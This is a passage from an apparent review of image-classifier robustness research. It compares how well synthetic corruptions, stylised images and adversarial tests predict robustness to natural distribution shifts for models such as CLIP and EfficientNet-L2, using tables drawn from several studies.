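BASIC, ALIGN and the larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, passed on natural shifts. All three were trained on at least 400 million captioned images. No model passed on artificial shifts, but BASIC and ALIGN had no published results on them. The 90% threshold may also be too high for the artificial sets, because damaged images can lower even a flawless model's score.

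CLIP and EfficientNet-L2 were the strongest models that the team could test directly, and the table compares their accuracy.

| Test set | EfficientNet-L2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 74.7% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6% | 59.6% |
| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet-C, published files | 76.1% | 58.1% |
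| Stylized-ImageNet | 57.0% | 35.5% |

EfficientNet-L2 beats CLIP by more than 21 points on Stylized-ImageNet, where a program has repainted the photographs, but CLIP leads by 13 points on real renditions. An evaluator who used Stylized-ImageNet to choose between them for classifying artworks would have picked the wrong model.

Feuer and colleagues do not report a correlation between natural and artificial robustness, but one can be calculated from their published scores. It is about 0.5 across the 16 models with both scores, and about 0.3 after allowing for clean accuracy. With so few models, a correlation of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

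CLIP's advantage on renditions may have little to do with robustness. Its training images came from the web and may have included many drawings and paintings, in which case ImageNet-R is hardly a shift for CLIP. Taori and colleagues raised the same concern about models trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for these models, because β comes from networks trained on ImageNet, and the ImageNet test set may itself be a shift for CLIP.

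### Does the finding hold for newer models?

Recent results on web-scale models are mixed. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that foundation models did well on controlled datasets but were often less effective on real-world ones. This fits the older finding, since good results under a designed shift did not reliably carry over to real-world data.

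Two methods for CLIP-type models improved results on both synthetic and natural shifts. *CLIP-RD* (2026) trains a smaller model to imitate CLIP. Compared with an earlier method of the same type, it raised accuracy on natural variants of ImageNet by 1.1 to 2.0 points and reduced errors on ImageNet-C. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) adapts CLIP while it classifies test images. It improved results on synthetic corruptions and beat the strongest rival by 0.7 to 1.7 points on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

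These gains are weak evidence that one kind of test predicts the other, because a method that makes a model more accurate in general would produce the same pattern. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure effective robustness on both kinds of shift for many web-scale models, in a comparison like that of Taori and colleagues. The 2022 results suggest that the older finding still held for CLIP, but we don't yet know whether it holds for the models now in use. Researchers may also need new synthetic tests, because web-scale training data may already contain many of the old alterations. *LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark designed for web-scale models.

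### Training that helps and tests that predict

A test predicts natural robustness if models that do well on it also do well on natural shifts, whatever the reason. A training method helps if the same network does better with it than without it, which can be true even when the test doesn't predict natural robustness, and vice versa.

Accuracy on a synthetic shift can correlate with robustness to a natural one even when training on the synthetic shift helps little. Of all the synthetic tests Taori and colleagues tried, accuracy on brightened images had the highest correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.56. But training a ResNet-50 on brightened images changed its effective robustness there only from −0.36 to −0.28. The correlation is also fragile, since it fell to 0.34 when the team made its own brightened images instead of using the published files, which also contain JPEG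 compression.

Robustness to colour changes also only weakly predicts robustness on video. Earlier researchers had reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and robustness across video frames, but Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 after allowing for standard accuracy. A network they tested that had been trained on images with altered saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. Across neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

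Training on synthetic images can help with some natural shifts. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) noted that studies using different test sets had reached conflicting findings. It introduced ImageNet-R and a training method called DeepAugment, which creates training images by distorting the internal calculations of a network that redraws pictures. Combined with another augmentation method, DeepAugment gave a ResNeXt-101 an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, but it gave no benefit on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

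Adversarial training also helped on renditions. One adversarially trained network beat its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart. Taori and colleagues saw similar benefits on sketches. This is probably because adversarial training discourages a network from using faint, small-scale patterns, which a drawing of a dog doesn't reproduce.

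Although the overall correlation was low, accuracy on corruptions was a good predictor of effective robustness on ImageNet-R for models with other kinds of robustness training, with a correlation of 0.76.

### Gains from stylised training images

Taori and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50s that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylised images.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
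|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 41.59% | −0.77 |
| Stylised images | 60.18% | 39.42% | 1.40 |
| Both | 74.59% | 47.91% | 0.55 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.72% | 43.96% | −0.04 |

Training on both kinds of image clearly improved accuracy on corruptions, by 6.3 points, even though corruptions are quite unlike style transfer. The gain on ImageNetV2 is doubtful, because the effective robustness of 0.55 is only just outside the range of −0.77 to 0.31 found among several ResNet-50s with ordinary training and about 76% clean accuracy.

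The network trained only on stylised images has the highest effective robustness in the table, but this means its accuracy is higher than a very low prediction. Going by the fitted line, it labels only about 49% of ImageNetV2 correctly, compared with about 63% for the network trained on photographs.

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined style transfer with a million training images generated by a diffusion model. They used AdaIN to apply the styles of 1,000 paintings to some of the original images and some of the generated ones. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, then tested them on corrupted versions of each dataset. The table gives results for a WideResNet. TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen simple edit to each training image.

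| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.43% | 48.84% | 61.95% | 24.61% |
| Stylisation | 78.94% | 62.27% | 64.21% | 34.82% |
| Generated images | 80.26% | 51.96% | 73.37% | 33.74% |
| Both | 81.25% | 63.69% | 73.09% | 39.23% |
| Both and TrivialAugment | 82.40% | 71.56% | 73.07% | 48.00% |

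Stylisation alone raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by more than 13 points without lowering clean accuracy. Generated images added much more to clean accuracy, especially on TinyImageNet. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs, which slightly inflates the figures but cannot account for gains this large. With longer training, their best networks reached 93.54% on corrupted CIFAR-10, 74.9% on corrupted CIFAR-100 and about 50% on corrupted TinyImageNet.

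The stylised images did not have to look realistic to be useful. Siedel and colleagues found that a network trained only on generated TinyImageNet pictures was most robust when every picture was stylised, even though this more than doubled the pictures' FID, a standard measure of how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones. They suggest that style transfer replaces the flawed textures of generated images, so that the network learns from their shapes instead.

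These tests show that training on one synthetic shift can improve robustness to others, but they give no evidence about natural shifts because they all used synthetic corruptions.

### One change or many

A synthetic test changes one aspect of a familiar image, for example by adding fog to a photograph of a bus. A photograph taken in real fog may also show headlights, wet roads and a different kind of bus, and the photographer may have stood closer. A model trained to handle fog can still fail because of these other differences.

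Changes in which objects and backgrounds appear together can be especially harmful. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model may learn to rely on the grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* found that such misleading associations were much harder for models than other shifts, even when several of the others occurred together. Noise, norm-bounded attacks and stylisation don't produce this kind of change, because they keep the photograph's layout and leave the cow in the same setting.

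If this explanation is right, a synthetic test should predict best when it closely imitates a particular natural shift, and there is some support for that. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene on real photographs taken in bad weather and on synthetic corruptions. They found a strong correlation between the two in mean performance. The task and the type of scene stayed the same, so the weather was a large part of what changed. However, such a correlation can also arise because some models are better at everything, which is why Taori and colleagues correlated effective robustness instead.

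### When a test need not predict the average

An adversarial test may be worth running even if its results don't predict performance on ordinary photographs. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to run one, which are to defend against a real attacker, to estimate worst-case behaviour, and to measure progress towards human-level abilities. The right test depends on the purpose. Someone protecting a spam filter has to consider what spammers know and can do, while someone studying a self-driving car may want to know the worst that could happen on the road.

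The case is strongest for security, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe as the main concern of research on adversarial examples. If a model's accuracy falls to zero at ε = 4/255, high average accuracy on ImageNetV2 doesn't protect it from an attacker who can alter its inputs.

The worst-case argument applies only to small shifts. A certified lower bound on robust accuracy holds for every change to the test images within ε, whatever its cause, but most natural shifts go far beyond ε. Training against small changes did not protect the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from fog, where they did much worse than a standard model.

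An ordinary attack does not provide even that guarantee, because it may miss errors. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats resistance to attack as a more tractable substitute for the true worst case.

The security and worst-case arguments do not apply to Stylized-ImageNet, because its paintings are chosen at random, not to imitate an attacker or find the worst case. An evaluator who uses it needs another reason, such as finding out whether a model depends on small-scale detail.
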